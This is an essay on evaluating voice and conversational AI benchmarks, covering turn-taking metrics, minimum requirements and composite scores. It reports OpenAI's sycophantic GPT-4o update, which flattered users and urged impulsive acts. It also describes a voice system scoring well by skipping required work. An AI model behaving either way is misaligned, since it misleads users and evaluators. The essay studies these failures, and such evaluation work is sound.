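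(The published results seem to involve some further step. With the published timing curves, this formula gives a system that never speaks about 0.6 even when the speaker wants an immediate answer, but the results table gives such a system 0.06 for turn-taking. The rankings are therefore easier to interpret than the scores themselves.)

Shamsaie and Modarressi tested eleven systems and found all of them too quick to reply. People replied within a second to 78% of requests for an immediate answer, but to only 7% of rhetorical questions. Moshi replied that fast 95% to 97% of the time. But the systems were too slow when speakers invited them to chime in. People started 63% of these responses before the speaker had finished, compared with 14% for PersonaPlex and under 6% for every other system.

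Five raters judged 1,280 further episodes to check the standard. Across 88 combinations of system and condition, TACT's scores had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the raters' judgements. The correlation was 0.46 for the fixed-window metrics of Full-Duplex-Bench and 0.62 for a fixed-window metric that also used the intent labels. About half of TACT's improvement therefore came from knowing the speaker's intent, and the rest from scoring time continuously.

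TACT also ranks the systems differently, with a correlation of only 0.55 between its ranking and a composite that Shamsaie and Modarressi reproduced from the Full-Duplex-Bench metrics. Most of the disagreement comes from Moshi, which is second on the older composite because of its speed but tenth on TACT. Without Moshi, the correlation rises to 0.85. Much of the remaining disagreement comes from Gemini 3.1 Flash Live with its thinking set to high, which waits longer before replying and rises from seventh on the composite to second on TACT.

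This is good evidence that TACT captures what listeners find appropriate in ordinary conversation, but some applications need a different standard. Annotators rated silence after an abandoned sentence as acceptable about half the time, but a caller to an emergency line who stops in mid-sentence may have collapsed. Timing norms also vary between groups of speakers. Shamsaie and Modarressi fitted a separate timing curve for each group with enough data, but used only English conversations. People scored between 0.84 and 0.87 in every group, while the best system scored 0.07 lower with speakers of Indian English than with North Americans. A developer who looked only at average latency could easily miss this gap.

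TACT's overall score is the plain average of its four categories, which are the same as Full-Duplex-Bench's. OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 comes first with 0.47, and Gemini with high thinking comes second with 0.46. Gemini scores higher on pauses and interruptions but lower on backchannels and turn-taking, so giving slightly more weight to the first two would reverse the order.

### How people score on the benchmarks

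If the arrows in a results table showed which direction is more natural, human conversations would get the best scores. *From Metrics to Natural Dialogue* tested this by scoring recorded human conversations in French with the Full-Duplex-Bench metrics. One set of recordings contains phone calls between Canadian friends and relatives, and the other contains hotel and tourist enquiries in European French. The pipeline in the table transcribes speech, writes a reply with a language model and reads it out in French, whereas PersonaPlex was built for English.

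| Metric | "Best" | Calls: people | Calls: PersonaPlex | Calls: pipeline | Hotel: people | Hotel: PersonaPlex | Hotel: pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses: takeover rate | 0 | 0.193 | 0.447 | 0.127 | 0.040 | 0.227 | 0.180 |
| Backchannels: takeover rate | 0 | 0.270 | 0.486 | 0.486 | – | – | – |
| Backchannels: frequency, per second | High | 0.114 | 0.110 | 0.019 | – | – | – |
| Backchannels: divergence in timing | 0 | 0.586 | 0.818 | 0.912 | – | – | – |
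| Turn-taking: takeover rate | 1 | 0.773 | 0.787 | 0.307 | 0.990 | 0.802 | 0.438 |
| Turn-taking: latency, seconds | Low | 0.172 | 0.883 | 8.252 | 0.329 | 1.132 | 8.180 |
| Interruptions: takeover rate | 1 | 0.860 | 0.733 | 0.953 | 0.921 | 0.868 | 0.895 |
| Interruptions: judge score | 5 | 1.930 | 0.145 | 1.385 | 2.829 | 0.151 | 3.471 |
| Interruptions: latency, seconds | Low | 1.585 | 0.347 | 5.230 | 2.153 | 0.596 | 4.572 |

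People fall short of the "best" values partly because of how they talk. Friends on the phone sometimes finish each other's sentences or mistake a pause for the end of a turn, which probably explains much of the 19% takeover rate in pauses. Some of the shortfall also comes from how the metrics are defined. In every turn-taking clip, the other person spoke within a second, yet the takeover rate in the calls is only 77%. Many of the missing replies may be single short words, such as "oui", which the metric counts as backchannels even when they fully answer a question.

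The divergence for backchannels isn't zero because one person on one occasion never matches the average pattern of a group. For the same reason, people score 0.86 on TACT instead of 1.

After an interruption, people took about two seconds to reply, probably because they had to work out what the other person wanted. PersonaPlex took about half a second, but the judge model scored its replies very low. In the hotel conversations, the same judge gave the pipeline a higher average score than it gave people. That comparison involves only 38 clips, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap (3.06 to 3.88 for the pipeline, 2.23 to 3.42 for people), so the pipeline may not be better. Still, it is hard to treat 5 out of 5 as the standard for natural conversation when people average less than 3.

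The two groups of people also differed from each other, with friends talking into 19% of pauses and the hotel operators into 4%. The operators weren't behaving quite naturally, because the callers believed they were talking to a machine. A company that wants its assistant to behave "like a person" therefore has to decide which people it means, and a hotel chain would choose differently from a companionship app.

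### Measuring distance from human conversation

Evaluators can also compare a system's whole pattern of behaviour with people's, without saying what it should do at any particular moment. Bokkahalli Satish, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Metrics for Evaluating Spoken Conversational Systems*, do this with the Conversational Distribution Score. They measure features such as speech rate, syllable length, the gap before a reply and each speaker's share of the talking time. For each feature they calculate

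score = 100 × *d*(system, contrast) / [*d*(system, human) + *d*(system, contrast)]

where *d* is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution would have to shift to become the other. A score of 100 means the system matches the human reference, and 0 means it matches a chosen contrast group. The reference consists of conversations that the participants themselves rated as successful.

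The results depend heavily on the contrast group. When Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues used moderately successful human conversations, the overall score matched listeners' preferences in five of the six possible comparisons between four commercial systems. When they used synthetic conversations, it matched in only three. Even five out of six is modest evidence, since a random ordering of four systems would do at least that well one time in six. For individual conversations, the score that used human contrasts had a correlation of only 0.22 with listeners' preferences. Syllable length alone reached 0.50, so combining the features diluted the most informative one.

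A less laborious method is to train a model on natural conversations and measure how well it predicts a new one. *TurnNat* (Zhang, Thebaud and colleagues, 2026) does this with a model that predicts who will be speaking over the next two seconds. The model was trained on 250 hours of conversation without anyone labelling the speakers' intentions. The method produces a single naturalness score, which lets developers compare different kinds of timing error but doesn't show them which behaviour to fix.

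### Minimum requirements

Some failures are serious enough that good results elsewhere shouldn't make up for them. A minimum requirement sets a pass-or-fail limit on these failures. For example, a recipe assistant that includes almonds in a biscuit recipe for a user who is allergic to them should fail, however quickly it replies.

A badly written requirement can encourage a different failure, such as an assistant that never suggests dangerous food because it refuses to suggest any food. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) avoids this by defining a guardrail as both the information an application may share and the information it must withhold. The application violates the guardrail if it releases prohibited content or withholds permitted content. NIST tried this on chatbots that discuss television series without spoilers, plan meals or plan trips. It told testers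 to try to cause both failures, for example by getting the television chatbot to reveal a twist or to withhold information about an actor's other shows.

Reporting the two kinds of violation separately helps, because a hidden allergen can kill, whereas an unnecessary refusal is annoying. Violations can also be hard to recognise. In one set of 741 judgements, NIST's annotators recorded 185 violations and could not decide in 111 cases.

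*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) sets out detailed requirements for chatbots that talk with people at risk of suicide. A language model plays 100 users, 10 of whom show no risk, and each user has two conversations with the chatbot. A judge model then answers up to 35 questions about each conversation, most of them yes or no. The questions cover whether the chatbot noticed the risk, asked about it directly, guided the user to human help, was supportive, and was clear about the limits of AI. In each area, the chatbot's behaviour counts as best practice, suboptimal, or having high potential for harm.

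The worst behaviour in an area decides its rating, so kind wording can't make up for failing to give a crisis number, as it could if the scores were averaged. The rubric rates missing a sign of risk as having high potential for harm, and rates a false alarm less severely, as suboptimal.

Clinicians can apply these rules consistently. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) describes an early trial in which clinicians' ratings were inconsistent and the judge model was more lenient than they were. The team then revised the rubric, turned it into a series of narrow questions and trained the raters. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the new version on 90 conversations, each rated by three clinicians. Agreement between clinicians, corrected for chance, was 0.77, and agreement between the judge and the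 clinicians' consensus was 0.81. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the test, so clinicians elsewhere might agree less.

Belli and colleagues publish a grid of 20 percentages for each chatbot, with no overall score, so a buyer who wants a minimum requirement still has to choose a limit, such as no conversations with high potential for harm. A chatbot that met this limit in all 180 conversations with at-risk users might still not be safe enough, because its true failure rate could be as high as 1.7%. OpenAI estimates that 1.2 million people a week express suicidal plans or intent to ChatGPT, and 1.7% of that is about 20,000 people. A full test costs only about $220 per chatbot, so a developer could afford many more conversations. A larger test would also need new simulated users, because developers can tune a chatbot to the published ones.

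### When experts disagree about the standard

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), applies fixed standards much more widely. It has 809 criteria, on topics from privacy to creativity. For each one, a judge model checks a conversation for a particular behaviour. The chatbot passes if a desirable behaviour is present (460 criteria) or an undesirable one is absent (349 criteria).

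The judge isn't told whether the behaviour is desirable. A program adds that afterwards. This is sensible because someone who disagrees with a standard can reverse or drop it without relabelling the conversations.

The judge matched the majority of outside experts in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.667. But the experts agreed much less with one another on the four criteria that several of them rated, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.12 and 0.54. They agreed least on whether a chatbot helped a user learn step by step. A judge can match the majority on such a criterion while many qualified people disagree with the verdict.

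Some of the criteria are also debatable. In one conversation, a simulated user was choosing between a secure job and a better one in another city. The chatbot offered a way to compare them, but the user got frustrated and demanded a definite answer. The chatbot then replied, "Turn down this offer." ImpactBench counts this as a failure because the chatbot made the decision for the user. Many people would agree, but others would find an adviser unhelpful if it refused to give a straight answer after several requests.

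All ten chatbots failed every test for undesirable behaviour in the group of criteria about intruding on users' planning. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say they need to check the criteria before blaming the chatbots, which is a reasonable precaution with any requirement that no chatbot meets.

### Whose preferences count

The people who act on a descriptive benchmark are usually developers and buyers, whose interests can differ from those of users. For example, a phone company might like an assistant that keeps talking when a customer tries to cancel a contract, but the customer would not.

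Users' ratings can also be misleading, as OpenAI found in April 2025 when it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after completing the release.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes a model update's sycophancy to the way the company combined its training signals. OpenAI scores a model's responses during training on several signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like them, and the weights on those signals shape the model's behaviour. The update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Because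 several things changed at once, the account doesn't show how much the ratings alone contributed.

Before the release, the automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because the other results were positive.

User approval is a poor guide here. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) notes that people give higher ratings to responses that affirm their views, even when those views are wrong. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of training chatbots on feedback from real users, reports that people often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries and flattery are common, but rarely to an early clarifying question. A model trained on these ratings therefore learns to give long answers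 rather than ask questions, and a developer who used them to decide how much weight to give clarifying questions would give too little. Agreement can also do harm. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) compared a chatbot that echoed users' beliefs with one that corrected them, and found that the agreeable one misled novices who were trying to solve problems.

OpenAI responded by making problems such as deception and unreliability grounds for blocking a release even when user tests look good, which in effect sets a minimum standard for these behaviours.

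This doesn't mean every behaviour should have a universal standard, because whoever writes the standard has values too. OpenAI wrote in an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that with 500 million weekly users, "a single default can't capture every preference". Belli and colleagues describe the choice of what to measure as a matter of power, and acknowledge that their simulated users mainly reflect American values. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues accept that no single idea of human flourishing is universal.

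This objection is strong against broad standards, such as those for warmth or how much advice to give, but much weaker against narrow ones. People from very different cultures can agree that a chatbot shouldn't hide an allergen. Leaving a standard out lets the developer decide, so it isn't neutral either. The best compromise is to keep requirements few and narrow, publish them, and let people outside the company challenge them, as the VERA-MH team did by inviting public comments before finalising its rubric.

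### A test for sorting behaviours

Four questions help to decide whether to describe a behaviour or require it.

1. **Would a well-informed user of some legitimate product want the opposite?** If so, describe the behaviour, or limit the requirement to products where users agree. The question is about users because buyers may have other interests, and about well-informed users because people tend to like flattery.
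2. **Is a failure so serious that good results elsewhere can't make up for it?** If not, describe it and let each developer choose a weight.
3. **Can trained people agree on whether it happened?** If not, report it as a diagnostic metric, which shows where a system may be failing but stays out of any overall score, until someone writes a clearer definition.
4. **Could a system pass by being useless?** If so, set a limit on the opposite failure as well.

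These are the results for some of the behaviours discussed so far:

| Behaviour | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a question before answering | Describe | Users want different things |
| Replying quickly | Describe, separately for each thing the speaker might want | The right delay depends on the speaker |
| Expressing empathy | Describe, with caution | Tastes differ, and raters often disagree about whether it occurred |
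| Helping a user learn step by step | Diagnostic | Experts disagree about whether it occurred |
| Agreeing with a false claim about medicine or money | Require, with a limit on needless contradiction | Users may like it at the time and suffer for it later |
| Including an allergen the user has mentioned | Require, with a limit on refusals | No allergic user wants it |
| Missing signs of suicide risk | Require, with a limit on false alarms | The harm is severe, and trained clinicians largely agree on the ratings |

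## Deciding whether to publish an overall score

Once an evaluator has set minimum requirements and put aside the metrics that are too unreliable to score, several behaviours usually remain on which systems differ. The evaluator can publish these side by side as a profile or combine them into a composite score. The argument against a composite score has three premises:

1. Systems that do better on one behaviour often do worse on another.
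2. Applications differ in how much they value each behaviour.
3. A composite score applies one set of weights to everyone.

It follows that the score will rank a worse system above a better one for some applications.

The first premise can hold even within a single model, as Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *D2*, which presents a method for turning a half-duplex voice model into a full-duplex one. The converted model takes in sound in chunks, and shorter chunks let it react sooner. With 80-millisecond chunks, their version of Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni answered after 0.52 seconds on average but stayed quiet in only 21% of Full-Duplex-Bench's synthetic pauses. With 1,040-millisecond chunks, it answered after 1.38 seconds and stayed quiet in 62%.

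Suppose a conversation contains ten pauses and ten points where the user wants an answer. At these rates, the fast version talks over about eight pauses and keeps the user waiting for 5 seconds in total, while the slow version talks over about four and keeps the user waiting for 14 seconds. The slow version is better for anyone who would wait more than about two seconds to avoid one interruption. Someone dictating a letter probably would and someone playing a quiz might not, but a composite score has to rank the two versions the same way for both.

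The argument doesn't apply to every pair of systems. A system is dominated if a rival is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one, and no weights can put a dominated system ahead of that rival. A score also misleads nobody if every user is on the same side of the break-even point, as they would be in the example if everyone were willing to wait five seconds to avoid an interruption. How often a composite score misranks systems therefore needs to be checked for each set of results.

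*Utility is in the Eye of the User* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2020) makes a related argument about leaderboards for language models. A leaderboard rewards only rank, so a model that improves from 80% to 85% accuracy gains nothing if it stays in fourth place, even though its users benefit from each improvement. If a simple model gets 78% on a task, a small neural network gets 81%, and a very large one gets 92%, many people would like a light model that gets 85%, but building one wouldn't earn first place. Leaderboards also tend to leave out size, energy use and delay. When GPT-3 came out, it set records on several tasks, although most researchers could not run it.

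This is a stronger objection to ranks than to scores, because a published score would show the rise from 80% to 85%. Users' gains can also depend on reaching a threshold. A bank that needs 95% accuracy before it can use a system gets little from that rise.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also assume that everyone agrees on whether higher or lower values of each metric are better. That is reasonable for accuracy and cost but less so for conversational behaviour. Some people want more clarifying questions and others want fewer, so a score that gives points for questions rewards behaviour that some people dislike. The case against a universal ranking is therefore stronger for conversation than for the language tasks Ethayarajh and Jurafsky had in mind.

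"Utility Is in the Eye of the User" concludes that no ranking can satisfy everyone. It suggests that leaderboards publish the figures practitioners care about, and let each user set the weights and filter out models that don't meet their needs. Dynascore, a later scoring system, also lets users change the weights.

### Twelve metrics and no total

*DUPLEXWORLD* (Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026) scored five commercial voice systems on twelve metrics across 3,825 conversations, without combining the metrics into an overall score. In five of the benchmark's six settings, a simulated customer phones about banking, insurance, travel, healthcare or a delivery, and the system has to look up information and change records. In the sixth, the system guides a pedestrian through a city by voice.

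Three metrics cover the conversation: the timing of turns, whether the conversation makes progress, and whether the system ignores sounds not meant for it. Five cover the task, including whether the system completed it, how reliably, and with how much effort. Four cover naturalness. One is a judge model's rating of whether the system stuck to its instructions and the facts, and the other three are scores from programs that predict how good the speech sounds.

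| Metric | Best system | Worst system |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed on a single attempt | Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 (49.0%) | Nova 2 Sonic (1.1%) |
| Timing of turns, 0 to 1 | GPT-Realtime-2.1 (0.653) | Gemini 3.1 Flash Live (0.388) |
| Progress of the conversation, 1 to 3 | Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 (1.81) | Nova 2 Sonic (1.01 to 1.03, depending on the setting) |
| Irrelevant sounds ignored, 0 to 1 | Nova 2 Sonic (0.96 to 0.995, depending on the setting) | GPT-Realtime-2.1 (0.414) |

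Timing was a poor guide to task completion, and sound quality was a worse one. GPT-Realtime-2.1 had the best timing but completed fewer tasks (43.3%) than Grok. Gemini had the worst timing but completed 39.8%, more than twice as many as GPT-Realtime-2.1-mini (18.8%). All five systems scored within a quarter of a point of each other on one five-point measure of sound quality, and the two OpenAI models sounded about equally good although the larger one completed 2.3 times as many tasks.

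Bhosale and colleagues average their results over the six settings, which hides a difference that matters to buyers. Grok leads GPT-Realtime-2.1 by almost six points overall, but on phone calls alone they are level, at 48.1% and 48.0%. The whole lead comes from guiding pedestrians, where Grok succeeded 53.3% of the time and GPT-Realtime-2.1 20.0%. A company that wants a phone agent should therefore ignore the overall lead and also look up its own industry, since GPT-Realtime-2.1 completed 20% of banking tasks and 67% of travel tasks.

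They don't publish a composite because the task score misses much of what happens in a conversation. A system could handle every overlap clumsily and lose no task points. This is a good reason to report task and conversation scores separately, but a composite could include both. Their results suggest a better reason not to publish one. Looking up a record takes time, and the delay lowers the system's timing score. A composite that requires good timing can therefore penalise a system for a lookup that the task needs.

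### How a system can score well by doing very little

Amazon's Nova 2 Sonic completed almost no tasks, but it was the best at ignoring irrelevant sounds in every setting. Its timing score of 0.566 was better than Gemini's and GPT-Realtime-2.1-mini's. Averaging its scores for timing and ignoring irrelevant sounds with equal weight would give it at least 0.76, compared with 0.53 for GPT-Realtime-2.1.

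The metric for irrelevant sounds is the easiest to score well on this way. The benchmark inserts about ten distractions into each call, such as vocal tics and remarks addressed to nobody, and measures the share that the system ignores, so a system that never reacts to anything would get a perfect score.

The benchmark's timing score measures how close each change of speaker was to being on time. A system that looks nothing up has fewer reasons to be late. In the delivery calls, Nova made fewer tool calls than the task needed in 77% of conversations and scored 0.63 for timing, while Gemini made too few in 10% and scored 0.44.

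Total silence would not work, because one unanswered turn reduces the timing score for the whole conversation to zero. On the phone, Nova could often answer without acting, and the caller would wait. The pedestrian kept walking and talking, so unanswered turns piled up and Nova's timing score fell to 0.06. (Amazon's service also cut these sessions short, so some of the fall may have had nothing to do with Nova's behaviour.)

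Even a task metric can reward inaction. One such metric checks only whether the company's records are correct at the end of the call, so a system that does nothing will pass if the right response is to refuse a request. Nova passed this check in 34% to 42% of conversations in four of the phone settings, but in only 5% of the delivery calls, where there was less to refuse. The benchmark can also require particular actions and statements for a task to count as completed, which is why Nova's completion rate is much lower.

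A profile can mislead just as a composite can if people read it one column at a time, so it should also be clear which columns should be read together. Bhosale and colleagues recommend publishing the share of conversations in which a system did less work than the task required. For Nova, this was 58% to 95% of phone calls, depending on the setting, which makes its record of ignoring distractions much less impressive.

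Across the 25 combinations of system and phone setting, task completion had a rank correlation of −0.85 with the share of unfinished work and −0.06 with timing. The first correlation is partly true by definition, because many tasks have a list of required actions, and a system that takes fewer actions than are on the list must have missed one. It is therefore more useful as a warning about the conversation metrics than as independent evidence of why systems fail.

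### Two scores with pass marks

*EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) publishes one score for accuracy and another for the caller's experience, and never adds them together. Each score is the share of conversations that pass every test in its group.

To pass on accuracy, the agent must leave the records in exactly the correct state, score at least 0.5 for keeping to its instructions and the facts, and score at least 0.95 for saying details such as confirmation codes correctly. To pass on experience, it must score at least 0.8 for the timing of turns and at least 0.5 each for progress and brevity.

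Bogavelli and colleagues chose pass marks because an average can hide a serious failure. Two of their twelve systems, both transcription-based pipelines, illustrate this.

| Language model in the pipeline | Timing | Brevity | Progress | Plain average | Conversations that pass on experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.283 | 0.835 | 0.737 | 0.618 | 0.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.561 | 0.685 | 0.612 | 0.619 | 27.3% |

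The averages are almost identical, but the GPT-5.4 pipeline hardly ever passes because its timing is so poor.

Choosing pass marks, like choosing weights, still requires a judgement about what matters. Timing accounts for nearly all the differences in the experience score, partly because its pass mark is the hardest to reach. The three most accurate pipelines took more than five seconds on average to answer when they had to use a tool. An airline whose customers are willing to wait five seconds for the right booking would want a lower pass mark for timing, which might change the ranking of the systems.

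Bogavelli and colleagues checked the pass marks against human judgement. On four of the metrics, the judge models' pass-or-fail decisions agreed well with those of linguists, with chance-corrected agreement of 0.66 to 0.86. But the linguists knew which ratings counted as a pass, so their agreement doesn't show that callers would choose the same pass marks. The comparison also left out timing, which a program calculates from timestamps.

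Keeping two scores narrows the choice without any weights. Eight of the twelve systems were dominated, so a buyer can ignore them. Of the other four, the GPT-5.4 pipeline was the most accurate, passing in 50.4% of conversations. GPT-Realtime-1.5 passed in 46.7% on accuracy and 57% on experience. A buyer who chose the pipeline over GPT-Realtime-1.5 would gain about 4 points of accuracy and lose 56 points of experience, so few buyers would need exact weights to decide between the two.

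EVA-Bench also has diagnostic metrics that count towards neither score. One measures how often a pipeline correctly transcribes names, dates and codes. Across the seven pipelines, it had a correlation of 0.93 with task completion, so it helps to diagnose failures. But a misheard booking code already makes the agent fail the task, so adding transcription to the accuracy score would count the same mistake twice. Models that work directly on audio also have no separate transcript to check.

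### A total that readers can take apart

*MTVA-Bench* (Mishra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) publishes an overall score. It tests only the language model inside a voice pipeline, using 490 simulated calls in seven languages. The task and the conversation each count for half of the score, because success in one can hide problems in the other. A polished apology can distract from a failed booking, and a caller can be left confused even when the booking succeeds. The paper calls the equal weights a design choice, and publishes both halves with their raw points so that readers can change the weights.

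Each half is

score = 100 × Σ *w*ᵢ*r*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ

where *r*ᵢ is the result of one check, from 0 to 1, and *w*ᵢ is its importance. For the task half, importance runs from 1 to 3, and *r*ᵢ is 0, 0.5 or 1. Suppose a model half completes an action of importance 3 and obeys a rule of importance 1. Its task score is 100 × (1.5 + 1) / 4 = 62.5. Checks that don't apply to a call drop out of both sums.

A program checks the tool calls. A judge model decides whether the agent met the other task criteria, such as getting consent before changing a record. A second judge rates the conversation without knowing what the task was. These are the results:

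| Model | Tool calls | Other task criteria | Task | Conversation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-sol | 63.2 | 82.7 | 73.6 | 74.1 | 73.9 |
| electron | 70.8 | 72.5 | 71.6 | 68.1 | 69.8 |
| gemini-3.6-flash | 68.3 | 64.8 | 67.9 | 56.6 | 62.3 |
| gpt-5.6-luna | 58.6 | 66.2 | 62.4 | 54.2 | 58.3 |
| gpt-5.2 | 65.5 | 59.0 | 62.9 | 44.9 | 53.9 |
| qwen3.8-27b | 64.2 | 62.2 | 62.8 | 36.3 | 49.5 |
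| phonellm | 28.2 | 41.2 | 35.2 | 31.6 | 33.4 |

Changing the equal split between task and conversation would alter almost nobody's choice of model, although an objection to the split would be correct in principle. The top model leads on both, so it stays first whatever the split. The order of all seven models stays the same until the task counts for about 95% of the total, when gpt-5.2 overtakes gpt-5.6-luna.

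The ranking changes more when the task score is split into its criteria. On tool calls alone, gpt-5.6-sol falls from first to fifth. If tool calls count for more than about 52% of the total, and the other task criteria and the conversation share the rest equally, electron comes first. A developer might reasonably choose such weights, because a program can check a tool call exactly, while Claude Opus 5 judges the other results. Mishra and colleagues have not yet compared Claude's scores with scores from people who don't know which model they are grading.

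Letting readers change the weights therefore helps only if they can do so at the level where the systems' ranking changes. With only the raw totals for each half, readers can't change the weight of a particular check, such as whether the agent got consent. They need the result of each check in each call to do that.

Weighting cannot correct for something the score leaves out. The judge found between 162 and 1,051 rule violations per model that no criterion covered. Mishra and colleagues recorded these but did not score them, so that a judge couldn't add penalties for some models and not others. Even electron, which ranked second, had at least one such violation in more than half of its calls.

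EVA-Bench's pass marks suit failures that ruin a call, such as reading out the wrong confirmation code, while MTVA-Bench's points suit differences of degree, such as how naturally the agent talks while it waits for a tool. Many applications involve both, so an evaluator could apply pass marks first and then use points to compare the systems that pass.

### The case for publishing a score

Buyers have to choose one system, so they have to weigh the metrics somehow. DuplexWorld's twelve metrics and six settings give up to 72 figures per system. With that many, a buyer may just count the figures on which each system does best, whether or not those figures matter. If a benchmark publishes an overall score with its weights, readers can at least criticize the weighting.

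A long table also makes selective quotation easy. Each of the five systems in DuplexWorld comes first on at least one metric, so each company could truthfully advertise a first place. Grok leads on completed tasks, GPT-Realtime-2.1 on timing, Nova on ignoring distractions and Gemini on one predictor of sound quality. GPT-Realtime-2.1-mini leads on another predictor, though by too little to be meaningful.

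Summaries of research can be selective too. The abstract of *D2* reports that the converted Qwen3-Omni took its turn 99.2% of the time, answered within 521 milliseconds and handled 99.5% of interruptions. It doesn't mention that the same version talked over 79% of pauses. Chang and colleagues report this in the body of the paper and list it as a limitation, but many readers will see only the abstract. An overall score that included pauses would have made the weakness harder to miss.

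A single number also makes progress easier to follow, provided its components stay the same. When Artificial Analysis launched its speech index in June 2026, GPT-Realtime-2 led with 77.2%, 1.5 points ahead of Grok. The index later dropped turn-taking. Artificial Analysis' *音声対話ベンチマークの方法論*, the Japanese edition of its methodology, also lists a newer version of the customer-service tasks and two additions, a preference score and a task success rate. An unchanged model could gain or lose several points between the two versions of the index. Its separate reasoning results would still be comparable, which is another reason to publish the component scores.

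The last argument is that other people will build a composite if the benchmark's creators don't. The creators know the flaws of each metric best, so their weights might be better than an outsider's. Full-Duplex-Bench is a good test of this argument because its original version had no overall score.

### What happened to Full-Duplex-Bench

Lin and colleagues have become more prescriptive. Version 1.5 of the benchmark tests what a system does when another voice overlaps with its own. A judge model labels whether the system responds to the new speech, resumes what it was saying, expresses uncertainty, or does something else. The benchmark also measures stop latency, the time from the start of the overlapping speech until the system stops talking.

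The first version of the paper interpreted the results in terms of applications. It recommended systems that give way quickly for emergency calls, and systems that keep talking for navigation and public announcements. It also warned that the results depend on the task and on how each model is meant to behave. The latest version replaces this advice with a table of expected behaviour:

| What overlaps with the system's speech | Expected behaviour | Stop latency | Response latency |
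|---|---|---|---|
| The user interrupts with a request | Respond | Low | Low |
| The user says "uh-huh" | Resume | High | Low |
| The user talks to someone else | Resume | High | Low |
| Other people talk in the background | Resume | High | Low |

For the last two rows, a brief check on whether the user was talking to the system is also acceptable.

The two versions report the same numbers but describe them differently. Gemini kept talking through 55% of interruptions, which the first version called "a preference for maintaining output continuity" and the latest calls "excessive floor-holding". The results table now has arrows, bold type for the best performance, and shading for the desired behaviour.

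For most purposes the new table is an improvement. A navigation system should stop when the driver corrects the destination and continue when a passenger chats to a friend. The table distinguishes these cases, unlike the advice to choose a system that "keeps talking". The table fits emergency calls less well. If a caller turns away and shouts "Is he breathing?" to someone in the room, the system should probably stop and listen, but according to the table it should carry on. The first version's warning about context would still be useful next to the table.

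Lin and colleagues still don't combine the four situations into one score, but others have built composite scores from the series, including Shamsaie and Modarressi, and Artificial Analysis. Chang and colleagues open their paper with a chart of models plotted by their own "FD-Score".

Chang and colleagues also present the separate metrics as results to maximise. For pauses, they report 100 minus the takeover rate, so that higher is better, as it is for turn-taking and interruptions, which makes the table easier to read. They leave out the backchannel tests, so a developer who wants a system that murmurs "mm-hmm" at the right moments would learn nothing about that from their results.

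This history supports the prediction that outsiders will produce an overall score if the metrics' creators don't, but it doesn't show that an official score would have stopped them. EVA-Bench published two scores of its own, and Bhosale and colleagues still borrowed from its individual metrics, including the one for timing, without using either. The more modest conclusion is that creators whose metrics will be summarised anyway should provide a summary that is easy to check and change.

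### A reporting format that serves both sides

A good report would start with the profile, because every other summary depends on it. It would state which metrics to read together, and report separately any behaviour that some users want more of and others want less of.

It would also show how uncertain the differences are. Bhosale and colleagues give a 95% interval for each result and decline to rank systems whose intervals overlap. This rule is sensible but can be too cautious when systems face the same tasks. In MTVA-Bench, the intervals for the top two models overlap, but Mishra and colleagues also compared the two call by call, which removes most of the variation in difficulty. They found gpt-5.6-sol ahead by 4.1 points, with an interval from 1.7 to 6.5.

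Neither kind of interval covers the choices made in setting up the test. In one part of DuplexWorld, GPT-Realtime-2.1's completion rate varied from 27% to 58% depending on which language model played the caller. A report should at least name those choices, and preferably include results from repeating some of the tests with different choices.

Item-level data would let readers change the labels as well as the weights. The JSALT 2026 Conversational AI Simulator workstream's archive has audio and transcripts for 7,997 system responses, one for each of the 727 clips in each of 11 runs of Full-Duplex-Bench. Someone who thinks "I see" should count as a backchannel could relabel the responses and recalculate every takeover rate without running the systems again.

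If the evaluator has a typical use in mind, the report can then offer a total with default weights and the reason for them. For the top two models in MTVA-Bench, the result might look like this:

| Part of the report | What it would contain |
|---|---|
| Profile | gpt-5.6-sol: tool calls 63.2, other task criteria 82.7, conversation 74.1. electron: 70.8, 72.5, 68.1 |
| Uncertainty | gpt-5.6-sol leads by 4.1 points on shared calls (95% interval 1.7 to 6.5), with one caller model and one judge model |
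| Item-level data | Every saved call, with the result and importance of each check |
| Default weights and reason | Half for the task and half for the conversation, because each can hide problems in the other |
| A way to change them | A calculator, with a note that electron takes the lead if tool calls count for more than about 52% and the other two parts share the rest equally |

The note in the last row is worth including even if few people use the calculator. A company can almost always find weights that favour its own product, but if the report states the weights at which the top-ranked product changes, buyers can see how far the company had to move the weights.

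## Turning an application's needs into weights

A calculator with adjustable weights helps only a developer who knows which weights to enter. Multi-criteria decision analysis, a family of methods for choosing between options that differ in several ways, offers a procedure. For conversational systems, the steps are:

1. Remove the systems that fail a minimum requirement.
2. Set aside any behaviour that an instruction can put right in every remaining system.
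3. For each remaining metric, state whether more is better, less is better or a middle range is best.
4. Put the metrics on a common scale.
5. Set the weights.
6. Combine the results, after checking that it makes sense to add them.

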